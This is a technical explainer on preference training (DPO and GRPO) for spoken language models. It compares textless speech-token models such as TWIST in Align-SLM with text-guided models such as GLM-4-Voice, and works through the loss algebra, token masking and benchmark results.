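# Preference training for spoken language models with and without text tokens

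## How the two kinds of model speak and how preferences train them

A spoken language model is a neural network that takes speech as input and produces speech as output. Older voice assistants chain three programs together: a speech recognizer turns the user's voice into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads the reply aloud. *WavChat*, a survey of the field by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), lists delay and the loss of anything text does not carry, such as emotion or speaking style, among the drawbacks of this chain. A spoken language model instead handles speech inside the core network.

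Developers usually build a spoken language model from a text language model, but they differ on whether it should still generate text when it speaks. A textless model generates only speech tokens, which are discrete codes for short slices of audio. A text-guided model also generates text tokens, which its speech depends on. Either kind can go through preference training, in which a judge compares several of the model's responses and the training makes the better ones more likely. Few studies have directly tested whether this training shapes content, coherence and safety more reliably when it works on speech tokens alone or when it can also work on text, and the question remains open.

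### A reply made only of speech tokens

Speech, unlike writing, does not come in ready-made symbols, so the developers of a textless model have to create them. *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) used a common method. HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech, turns a recording into 25 vectors per second. A clustering algorithm, k-means, matches each vector to the nearest of 500 clusters, and the number of that cluster is the speech token. When a number repeats in a row, the tokenizer keeps one copy. A few seconds of speech become dozens of integers, which mostly record the content of the speech.

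Like any text model, the model then predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, appends it and repeats. Lin and colleagues used TWIST, a speech model with 1.3 or 7 billion parameters, and gave it about three seconds of speech to continue. A separate network called a vocoder converted the continuation's tokens back into a waveform. TWIST is "textless" in the sense that it never writes a word when it generates speech, but its developers initialized it from a text language model before training it on speech.

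The approach needs only recordings, so it could serve languages that have no script, and it can reply without the delay of generating text first. But each speech token carries very little information. Lin and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict the next token may miss meaning that spans many seconds, and they describe typical output as repetitive, ungrammatical and only loosely related to the prompt.

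### A reply guided by text

GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese and English voice chatbot, is an interleaved model, which alternates blocks of text tokens with blocks of speech tokens in one stream. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, made the speech tokens by adding a layer to the middle of Whisper, a speech recognizer, that converts the signal into discrete codes at 12.5 per second. The model writes 13 text tokens, then 26 speech tokens (about two seconds of sound), and repeats.

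Take an invented reply of 40 text tokens that lasts 12 seconds when spoken, which makes 150 speech tokens. The stream would run:

> 13 text → 26 speech → 13 text → 26 speech → 13 text → 26 speech → 1 text → 72 speech

At the end of the third speech block, the model has written 39 of its 40 text tokens, while the audio has reached only the sixth of its twelve seconds. Zeng and colleagues chose the ratio of one to two because text has to run ahead of speech, or the speech tokens would have no words to follow. Once the text is complete, the model generates the remaining speech. The user does not wait long for the first sound, which needs only 23 text and speech tokens in all, because the speech decoder, which ends in a vocoder, can start on 10 speech tokens.

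In an ordinary interleaved model, the text tokens are a transcript of the words about to be spoken, which makes them an attractive place to apply training. They contain no hidden reasoning. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *STITCH* because they wanted to add such reasoning. Their version of GLM-4-Voice generates about 80 tokens per second on one A100 processor, or about 160 in the two seconds a speech block takes to play. The next pair of text and speech blocks needs 39 of them, which leaves about 121 for reasoning that the user never hears.

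Other text-guided models, including Moshi, Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni in Ji and colleagues' grouping, produce text and speech in parallel. Text is much shorter than the matching speech, so the two streams must be aligned. Mini-Omni pads the text to the length of the speech, and the network learns which word belongs where, while Moshi's developers supply the timing of each word during training. In *DrVoice* (2025), the shared layers of the language model compute one internal state at each step. A text head uses this state to predict a text token, and at the same time a speech head uses it to predict a group of speech tokens. Speech in a parallel model therefore depends on text through shared internal states and the tokens of earlier steps, whereas in an interleaved stream the relevant words come before the speech. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes thinker-talker models,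 which produce text in one stage and speech in a later one.

Zeng and colleagues tested their base model, before any dialogue training, on spoken questions that it answered either in text or in speech. It was more accurate in text. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it got 39.1% right in text and 26.5% in speech, and on Web Questions it got 32.2% and 15.9%. Evidently the model could produce some correct answers in text that it could not reliably produce in speech, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that a capable voice chatbot still needs textual guidance.

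Text guidance helps only if the speech follows the text. Zeng and colleagues transcribed the spoken replies of several finished chatbots and counted how many words differed from the text the same model had written. The word error rate was 5.7% for GLM-4-Voice, 8.0% for Moshi, 9.2% for LLaMA-Omni and 25.3% for Mini-Omni. Some of those errors will have come from the speech recognizer, but the differences between models are still large enough to matter for preference training. Even if training improved the text of a model like Mini-Omni, about one word in four would be changed in the speech.

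### From imitation to preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training. Developers collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them token by token, so every position in the response has a correct answer. SFT can already treat text and speech differently. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GLM-4-Voice learned text replies faster than spoken ones, so they split each training example in two and masked the loss on one type of token in each half. They trained on speech output for 20 passes over the data and on text output for 4.

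A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The rejected response gives the model an example of what to avoid, which imitation does not provide. People could mark the responses, but listening to thousands of recordings is slow and expensive, so developers commonly use another model instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They usually sample several responses from the model being trained, have the other model score them, and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

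Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a measure of how far training has shifted the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss that Lin and colleagues minimize compares this shift for the two responses in a pair:

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\bigl(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\bigr)\right)\right]$$

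Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may depart from the reference.

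The fraction in $r(y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. At the start it equals 1 for both responses, so $r(y_c)$ and $r(y_r)$ are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$ and the loss drops to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between $r(y_c)$ and $r(y_r)$, so it would fall just as far if both responses became less likely, with the chosen one's probability falling to a half of its starting value and the rejected one's to an eighth.

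Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares responses generated during training instead of using fixed pairs. For each prompt, the current model produces a small group of responses (Chen and colleagues mostly use four), and the judge scores each one. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, and every token in a response gets the same relative score. To prevent abrupt changes, GRPO caps how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from the reference model. If all the responses in a group score the same, their scores provide no training signal.

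In practice, DPO can use preference pairs that developers prepared in advance, while GRPO needs new judgments throughout training. For a spoken model, each judgment can require a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues rejected online scoring as computationally infeasible because every sample would have to pass through a vocoder, a speech recognizer and a language model to be scored.

### What the judge examines and which tokens the loss changes

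Preference training for speech involves two separate decisions, which descriptions tend to conflate. One is what the judge receives. It may get the recording itself or a transcript that a speech recognizer makes from the finished audio. With a text-guided model, the judge can instead read the model's own text tokens and ignore the sound. This takes less computation and avoids the recognizer's mistakes, but the judge cannot detect errors that arise when the model turns its text into speech.

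The other decision is loss scope, the set of tokens on which the preference loss acts. A model assigns a probability to a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the DPO formula is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A full-token loss keeps every term in the sum. A text-token loss keeps the terms for text positions and drops the rest, in the frozen reference model as well as in the model being trained. For the invented 12-second reply above, that is 190 terms against 40. GRPO allows the same restriction, since its loss is also a sum over tokens.

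A preference loss computed only on text tokens can still change how an interleaved model sounds, because the same weights produce both text and speech tokens. Chen and colleagues run SFT on all tokens alongside their text-token preference loss, partly to keep the speech from changing.

The two decisions are independent of each other, and a pair of studies happens to have made them in opposite ways:

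| Study | What the model generates | What the judge receives | What the preference loss acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (Align-SLM) | Speech tokens only | A Whisper transcript, scored by the language model Mistral 7B | Speech tokens |
| Chen and colleagues (WavAlign) | Text and speech tokens | The audio of the reply, scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text tokens |

The phrase "audio-only preference training" is therefore ambiguous. It fits Align-SLM if it refers to the tokens that the loss changes, and WavAlign if it refers to the judge's input. It fits WavAlign only loosely, because a judge that receives audio may still be grading words. Chen and colleagues instruct the judge in one of their published scoring prompts to ignore the voice completely and grade the content as if from a transcript.

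A textless model has no text tokens, so its developers cannot choose whether to apply the loss to text or speech. They can choose only the judge, and if the judge reads transcripts, the training signal still depends on text. Lin and colleagues describe their framework as purely speech-to-speech, which is accurate for the model, but its preference labels come from transcripts. A transcription error by Whisper can therefore cause a good continuation to be rejected. The judge also has no basis for preferring the warmer or clearer of two continuations with the same words, because their transcripts are identical. Even for languages without a script, which make textless models appealing, Lin and colleagues suggest translating the speech into a high-resource language so that a text model can score it.

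## What the training objective implies about credit for content and sound

DPO compares two responses through a sum over their tokens, so a developer can work out before training, using algebra, some effects of choosing which tokens the loss includes. These effects hold for any model. Others depend on quantities that only experiments can measure, such as how closely the speech tokens vary with the quality of an answer.

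### Splitting the sum by token type

Chen and colleagues group the terms of a mixed response's log-likelihood by token type. If $T$ is the set of text positions in response $y$ and $S$ the set of speech positions, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\in T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_{t\in S}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The frozen reference model's log-likelihood splits in the same way, so the shift $r(y)$ in the DPO formula is a text part plus a speech part, $r_T(y)+r_S(y)$. For one preference pair, the full-token loss is

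$$L_{\text{full}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\,r_T(y_c)-r_T(y_r)+r_S(y_c)-r_S(y_r)\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

and the text-token loss drops the speech terms:

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\,r_T(y_c)-r_T(y_r)\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The text margin is $r_T(y_c)-r_T(y_r)$, and the speech margin is $r_S(y_c)-r_S(y_r)$. StepFun's Step-Audio Team (2025) used the masked form to train a voice model in *Step-Audio-AQAA*, writing it as the ordinary DPO sum with an indicator that equals 0 at every audio token.

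Text and speech remain dependent after the split. In a thinker-talker model, the text comes first, so the text sum is the log-probability of the text alone. In an interleaved model, each text term also depends on any speech tokens before it.

### When the speech terms ought to be zero

The best formal argument for dropping the speech terms comes from the derivation of DPO itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a model that should earn a high reward $R(x,y)$ without moving far from the reference model. The optimal model for that goal is

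$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(R(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

If the model writes all its text before speaking and the reward depends only on the text, the exponential has the same value for every way of speaking a given text. It changes how likely each text is but leaves the probability of the speech given the text the same as in the reference model, so $r_S$ is zero for every response. A text-token loss assumes this, which is correct under these conditions, whereas a model trained with a full-token loss has to learn it from data.

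For an interleaved model the result is only approximate, because an early block of speech may affect which words the model writes next. The optimal model would then assign higher probability to speech that leads to better words. The correction is small if the later text hardly depends on the earlier speech, but its size has to be measured.

The argument fails once the reward depends on the sound. Two recordings of the same text can then earn different rewards, so the optimal model has to change its speech probabilities, but the text-token loss has no term that would change them. If the judge scores sound and the loss covers only text tokens, the text can also get credit for the sound. Chen and colleagues build their DPO pairs from eight sampled replies, each with a semantic and an acoustic score from 1 to 5. They average the two scores, then pair the best reply with the worst if the averages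 differ by at least 0.5. If the best reply has a semantic score of 4 and an acoustic score of 5, and the worst has scores of 4 and 3, the averages are 4.5 and 3.5, so the pair qualifies. A text-token loss would then favor the first reply's text over an equally good one because its recording sounded better.

### One coefficient for the whole response

Under a full-token loss, the gradient for a pair is

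$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{full}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Bigl[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})\Bigr]$$

where $m$ is $\beta$ times the text and speech margins together. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, but every token in the pair shares it. If a rejected answer names the wrong capital city in clear, well-paced speech, the rejected sum acts against the clear speech as well as the wrong name. The same thing happens in text models. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out that a rejected solution to a maths problem may contain correct arithmetic, which DPO penalizes along with the mistake.

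Equal coefficients do not give every token an equally large gradient, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. Dutulescu and colleagues give the size of the gradient at the model's output scores (the sum of its absolute values) as $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token. A token with a probability of 0.95 contributes 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.2 contributes 1.6. The speech tokens' share of the update could therefore be larger or smaller than their share of the sequence, depending on how predictable they are and how their gradients add up. Chen and colleagues measured most of the gradient energy in the text.

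Nor does a negative term guarantee that the rejected response becomes less likely. The chosen response usually contains clear speech too, and its sum pulls the other way. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the net effect of one small training step. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods and $C$ for a positive constant,

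$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx C\bigl(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\bigr),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx C\bigl(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\bigr)$$

If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $-C$ and that of the rejected one by $-4C$. Both become less likely, yet the margin grows. With squared lengths of 9 and 4, both would become more likely. Yuan and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that the inner product grows as two responses share more tokens. Two replies in the same synthetic voice may well share many speech codes, but whether this aligns their gradients has to be measured.

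### A ten-second reply in numbers

Step-Audio-AQAA uses two audio tokenizers, one producing 16.7 tokens per second and the other 25. A ten-second reply therefore has about 417 speech tokens, compared with perhaps 40 text tokens.

If training has shifted the text log-ratio sums of a chosen and a rejected reply of this length to $+2$ and $-1$, the text margin is 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the text-token loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.554.

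Now suppose that the speech has nothing to do with the preference, and that each speech token's log-ratio is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. (These values are illustrative, not measurements.) If all the noise is independent, the variances add over the 834 speech tokens in the pair, and the speech margin has a standard deviation of

$$0.1\times\sqrt{834}\approx 2.9$$

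which is almost as large as the text margin. If the noise is roughly normal, it will outweigh the text margin and reverse the overall ranking in about 15% of such pairs. The same noise on the 80 text tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.9.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because neighboring speech tokens come from the same sound and every token in a reply comes from the same voice. Changing it moves the result in either direction:

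| Assumption about the noise | Standard deviation of the speech margin |
|---|---|
| Independent across all speech tokens | 2.9 |
| Correlation of 0.01 between any two speech tokens in the same reply | 6.6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the two replies' speech sums, otherwise independent | 2.0 |
| Independent, with GLM-4-Voice's rate of 12.5 speech tokens per second | 1.6 |

Even a tiny correlation between tokens within a reply more than doubles the noise, because it applies to tens of thousands of token pairs. A change common to both replies cancels in the subtraction if the replies are equally long. If one reply is 100 tokens longer and training has lowered every speech token's log-ratio by 0.01, the length difference alone shifts the margin by 1.

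The noise changes the pair's weight only modestly. The weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is about 0.43 under the text-token loss and ranges from 0.36 to 0.50 when the speech margin is included and varies by one standard deviation on either side of zero. The gradient changes more, because it gains 834 speech terms alongside its 80 text terms. The speech terms are present from the first step, when the model still equals its reference and every log-ratio is zero.

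The main argument for keeping the speech terms is that a weak but consistent signal adds up faster than noise. If the speech tokens in the example averaged $+0.005$ in the chosen reply and $-0.005$ in the rejected one, the speech margin would average 4.2, more than the text margin and more than the independent noise. Dropping the speech terms would then discard most of the evidence. The argument for the text-token loss therefore depends less on the number of speech tokens than on the assumption that their average is zero. Whether that assumption holds depends on the judge and the data.

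### What a text-token loss cannot reach

For a textless model, both sums in $L_{\text{text}}$ are empty. The loss stays at its starting value of 0.693 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. Saini and colleagues note the same result for text pairs in which their mask removes every token.

One way this loss can still change a text-guided model's speech is by improving the text that the speech tokens follow. The content of the audio can then improve even if the model speaks any given text exactly as before. How much of the improvement reaches the audio depends on how faithfully the speech follows the text, which varied widely among the chatbots that Zeng and colleagues tested.

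The text and speech tokens also share weights. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of the speech in a fixed response $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta \sum_{t\in S}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_T)\,\bigl\langle \nabla_\theta r_S(y),\ \nabla_\theta r_T(y_c)-\nabla_\theta r_T(y_r)\bigr\rangle$$

where $m_T$ is $\beta$ times the text margin. If the speech gradient is at right angles to the text gradients, the step leaves the speech alone. That is good news for a voice that already sounds natural, and bad news for one that needs fixing. If the gradients are not at right angles, the speech will move, but nothing in the loss makes it move toward better sound. The loss doesn't hold the speech in place either, since its value stays the same however far the speech probabilities drift. Protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the SFT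 that Chen and colleagues run alongside.

The more serious gap concerns audio that departs from its text. Suppose two replies contain the same written sentence, "Take fifteen milligrams", but the audio of one has "fifty" instead of "fifteen". A transcript judge would almost certainly detect the difference and reject that reply. In a thinker-talker model, the two text sums are identical, so the text margin is zero throughout training and the pair has no effect. In an interleaved model, the later text terms may differ slightly because they follow different speech tokens, but changing their probability does not correct the number in the audio. A better judge can't fix this, because the text-only loss omits the speech tokens that caused the error. A full-token loss includes them, but it also spreads the penalty over the rest of the recording.

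### Weights between everything and nothing

Masking tokens is the crudest way to assign credit, and whether it helps depends on which tokens are masked. Saini and colleagues tested this on text models by dropping the most frequent tokens, such as "the" and punctuation, from the DPO sums. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking about 50 token types raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, from 50.4% to 53.1%. Masking about 100 types lowered it to 42.7%. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%, but this is a weak control because the 50 frequent types make up about 36% of response tokens, and 50 types drawn at random from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 would usually cover far fewer.

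They also checked whether the masked tokens carried any information about the preference. A reward model that scored only the frequent tokens matched human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance, compared with 61.4% when it scored only the remaining tokens. A comparable check for speech would measure how often the sound predicts the label when the words are the same.

Dutulescu and colleagues give each rejected token its own weight instead of using a mask. They compare the token's gradient with the gradients of chosen responses and weaken the penalty where the two point the same way. Their formula keeps the weights between about 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token is still penalized. On a 7-billion-parameter text model, the method beat ordinary DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks, a small gain. For spoken replies, the same idea could reduce the penalty on fluent speech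 in a rejected answer without excluding all speech from the loss.

GRPO also allows different scores to act on different tokens. In *DuraS2ST*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a speech translator for uses such as dubbing, where the translation has to last as long as the original. The model plans its wording in text, then generates the speech. A translation-quality score acts on both stages, while a duration score acts only on the speech stage, so audio of the wrong length does not count against a correct plan. GRPO training as a whole raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 24.9 to 27.3 for Chinese to English. That comparison adds the rewards and the separate credit at once, so it does not show how much the separation contributed.

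All these methods assume that DPO needs help finding the responsible tokens, but researchers dispute this. In *From r to Q* (2024), a trained DPO model scored a correct answer and a copy with a false job title and salary. The log-ratios stood out at the false tokens and were comparable elsewhere, although the training labels covered whole responses. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports nearly uniform values across tokens in its example, with lower ones for several errors. Each example uses a single pair of texts, so neither establishes how often DPO finds the responsible tokens. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) add in *Se-DPO* that each token's contribution changes substantially during training, which counts against any fixed weighting, including a permanent text mask.

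Speech makes the task harder. The ten-second reply has about ten speech tokens for every text token, so a single wrong word spans a run of speech tokens that also encode the voice and pacing. DPO would have to lower the probability of that run without making the voice less likely.

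## Experiments on models that generate only speech tokens

Lin and colleagues appear to have been the first to try preference training on a textless model, in November 2024. They had noticed that TWIST produced sensible continuations on some attempts and nonsense on others, and they wanted to train it to produce sensible ones more consistently.

### Turning five continuations into a preference pair

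The prompts came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Lin and colleagues discarded recordings shorter than six seconds and cut the rest at the word boundary nearest to three seconds. Earlier researchers had cut at exactly three seconds, which can split a word and cause transcription errors that distort the score.

TWIST then sampled five continuations of each prompt. Mistral 7B rated the Whisper transcript of each one from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to consider how likely the continuation was, given the prompt, and whether it made sense, without being too strict. The paper illustrates the procedure with the prompt "a man was looking in from the corridor behind":

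| | Excerpt from the continuation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "He said, I have a book you read" | 3 | Can be chosen |
| 2 | "the startling effect of the diamond" | 1 | Can be rejected |
| 3 | "he saw the little man pressing in a silk sash" | 2 | Left out |
| 4 | "When he heard the dog talking to him" | 1 | Can be rejected |
| 5 | "And the door opened, and he heard the words" | 3 | Can be chosen |

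Ties are broken at random, so this prompt could produce any of four pairs. The scores are rough. For example, Mistral rated the third continuation lower than the remark about a book, though in full it has someone at an open window catching sight of a little man, which arguably suits the prompt better. None of the five continuations is good prose, but a chosen continuation at this stage only has to be moderately relevant.

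Textless models also tend to repeat themselves, so Lin and colleagues added a filter based on auto-BLEU, the share of two-word sequences that occur more than once in a text. In "he said he said he went", four of the five sequences recur, which gives 0.8. Most of the real audiobook continuations scored below 0.1, while TWIST's often scored between 0.1 and 0.3, so they set the limit at 0.1. With $s$ for the Mistral score and $a$ for auto-BLEU, the rule for the first round was

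$$\text{chosen: } s\ge 3 \text{ and } a\le 0.1,\qquad \text{rejected: } s\le 1 \text{ or } a>0.1$$

A repetitive continuation therefore counts as rejected even if Mistral gives it a 5.

Most prompts produced no pair, because more than half of TWIST's continuations scored 2, which fell between the thresholds. The training data therefore came only from prompts for which the model generated both a good and a bad continuation. The 7B model yielded 63,107 pairs from about 247,000 LibriSpeech recordings, and the 1.3B model yielded 39,566.

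To run DPO on these pairs, Lin and colleagues froze TWIST's own weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the network. They used 64 A100 processors. Over the full 100,000 steps, with a batch size of 512, the 7B model would have been trained on each pair about 800 times, but they kept the checkpoint that ranked held-out pairs best, which may have come earlier.

The trained model then generated new continuations for a second round with stricter thresholds. A chosen continuation had to score at least 4, and a rejected one at most 2, a score previously treated as neutral. The 7B model produced more pairs than before (71,944), but the 1.3B model produced only 20,942, presumably because few of its continuations scored at least 4.

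### Tests in which the model never speaks

Researchers usually compare textless models on tests that require no generation. The model receives two recordings and computes the average log-probability per speech token for each:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The answer counts as correct if the better recording gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

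Two of the tests, sWUGGY and sBLIMP, come from the ZeroSpeech 2021 benchmark. sWUGGY pairs a real word with an invented one that sounds similar, such as "manufacture" and "manufelture". sBLIMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "What dentist is Angela working with?" and "What is Angela working with dentist?" Both examples are from *Spoken Language Modeling with Duration-Penalized Self-Supervised Units* (2025).

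StoryCloze presents a short story with two possible endings. In Topic StoryCloze, the wrong ending is taken at random from another story, so a change of subject often gives it away. In Spoken StoryCloze, the wrong ending is plausible, so choosing correctly takes some common sense. People score 90.2% on Topic StoryCloze and 79.2% on Spoken StoryCloze. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) trained a text model on transcripts of 60,000 hours of audiobooks as a reference, and it scored 89.2% and 54.6%. A textless model's score in the mid-fifties on Spoken StoryCloze is therefore not necessarily due to the difficulty of modeling speech.

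*Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) points out that, in sWUGGY and sBLIMP, the probability of a recording also depends on the speaker, the intonation and the acoustics. On these tests, a model could therefore prefer the grammatical recording for reasons unrelated to grammar.

The tests have a further problem for preference training because they measure relative likelihood, which DPO changes directly. A model may score higher without improving what it says in generated speech. Lin and colleagues therefore also generated continuations, asked GPT-4o to rate the transcripts from 1 to 5, and had people listen to some of the continuations.

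### Gains on the 7B model

Preference training improved the 7B model on every measure in this table, whichever version of the training data it used:

| Training of TWIST 7B | sWUGGY (%) | sBLIMP (%) | Spoken StoryCloze (%) | Topic StoryCloze (%) | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 58.8 | 55.1 | 75.4 | 2.70 |
| LibriSpeech, one round | 75.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 83.8 | 3.50 |
| LibriSpeech, two rounds | 75.5 | 61.4 | 58.2 | 85.6 | 3.56 |
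| More audiobooks, one round | 77.5 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 85.6 | 3.46 |
| More audiobooks, two rounds | 77.9 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 86.8 | 3.50 |

Most of the improvement came from the first round on LibriSpeech, which accounts for 8.4 of the 11.4 points gained on Topic StoryCloze and 0.80 of the 0.86 gained on the GPT-4o rating. Adding 673,000 recordings from a larger audiobook collection raised the number of first-round pairs to 234,195 and improved scores on most benchmarks, but GPT-4o rated the resulting speech no higher. The final StoryCloze scores slightly exceeded those Lin and colleagues list for SPIRIT-LM and Moshi, two models trained with text.

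They also ran a third round on LibriSpeech, with thresholds of 5 and 3. Topic StoryCloze had stopped improving by then, but the other measures reached their best values after this round.

Benchmark scores can diverge from the quality of generated speech. After two rounds on the larger dataset, the 1.3B model scored 80.0% on Topic StoryCloze, which tests whether a model can recognize a fitting ending, compared with 75.4% for the untrained 7B model. However, GPT-4o rated the 1.3B model's continuations lower, at 2.43 against 2.70.

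The most visible change in the generated examples is that the sentences are more coherent. Given a prompt about someone who "lived among men", the 7B model without preference training ended with "possible only, easy, only, and", while the trained model produced a complete sentence about a man who came to know others who still loved him. The models only continued audiobooks, so the results provide little evidence about factual accuracy. The experiments did not test safety.

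The penalty on rejected continuations did not noticeably damage the voice, as measured by MOSnet, a network that predicts how people would rate audio quality. The 7B model's rating rose from 3.80 to 4.09 after two rounds on LibriSpeech, and the 1.3B model's rating barely changed after one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the speech recognizer helps, because unclear speech causes transcription errors, which lower a continuation's score.

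The choice of tokens probably matters too. TWIST's tokens mostly encode content, and much of the sound comes from a separate vocoder that preference training does not change. If a model's tokens also encode the speaker's voice and emotion, preference training could degrade them, and this experiment does not show how well such a model would perform.

### More training or better feedback?

Any model may improve if it trains for longer on suitable data. To check this, Lin and colleagues gave the 1.3B model further next-token training on the same data, without preferences. They also tried a different source of preferences, perplexity, which rewards text that a language model finds predictable. The table compares both with DPO on Mistral's ratings, after one round on LibriSpeech:

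| Measure | Before | Next-token training | DPO with perplexity | DPO with Mistral's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sWUGGY (%) | 71.8 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| sBLIMP (%) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| Spoken StoryCloze (%) | 52.7 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Topic StoryCloze (%) | 69.7 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o rating | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Mistral rating | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
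| Perplexity (lower is more predictable) | 114.9 | 116.3 | 52.1 | 100.5 |

Next-token training raised the 1.3B model's score on Topic StoryCloze by only 1.0 point, compared with 4.5 for DPO with Mistral's ratings, and lowered its sWUGGY score by 0.9. More exposure to audiobooks therefore does not explain DPO's improvement, at least for the 1.3B model. The 7B model gained more from DPO, but there is no equivalent control for it.

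The control leaves one alternative open because "the same data" could mean the original recordings or the continuations that Mistral preferred. If it means the recordings, then training the model only to imitate its own best continuations might have produced some of the same gain, and the contribution of the rejected continuations is unknown. This matters for the comparison with text-guided models, whose developers can also choose between imitating good replies and contrasting them with bad ones.

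### Why perplexity was a poor judge

For a transcript of $n$ text tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that continues a prompt $x$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid x,w_{<i})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a text model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Lin and colleagues took the continuation with the lowest perplexity as chosen, provided it passed the repetition filter, and the one with the highest as rejected.

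The training reduced perplexity, its target, from 114.9 to 52.1. The model also improved at grammar, gaining 2.1 points on sBLIMP, more than it did with Mistral's ratings. But its score on Topic StoryCloze dropped by 2.0 points, which suggests that it became no better at staying on the subject and may have become worse.

The effect on generated speech is less clear than the paper suggests. Lin and colleagues describe the continuations as slightly worse than those of the untrained model, but the reported GPT-4o and MOSnet ratings rose by 0.03 and 0.01. These differences are too small to show whether the speech got better or worse. It is safer to conclude that halving the perplexity brought no noticeable improvement in what the model said.

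They suspect that perplexity puts too much weight on grammar and too little on meaning and relevance, and the scores are consistent with this. Common phrases are easy to predict after almost any prompt, so a bland continuation can score better than a relevant one that contains an unusual name or event. The repetition filter catches only phrases that recur within a continuation, so it misses a cliché that appears once.

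Both versions used the same speech tokens, loss and starting model. The feedback for both came from the text model Mistral 7B, based on its probabilities in one case and its ratings in the other. Their results on Topic StoryCloze still differed by 6.5 points.

The comparison is imperfect because the rating thresholds discard prompts whose continuations are all about equally good, while the perplexity rule has no minimum difference. Some of the perplexity-based pairs may therefore have contained little to learn from. Still, the comparison suggests that a poor text-based judge can make a textless model less coherent even when the optimization works as intended.

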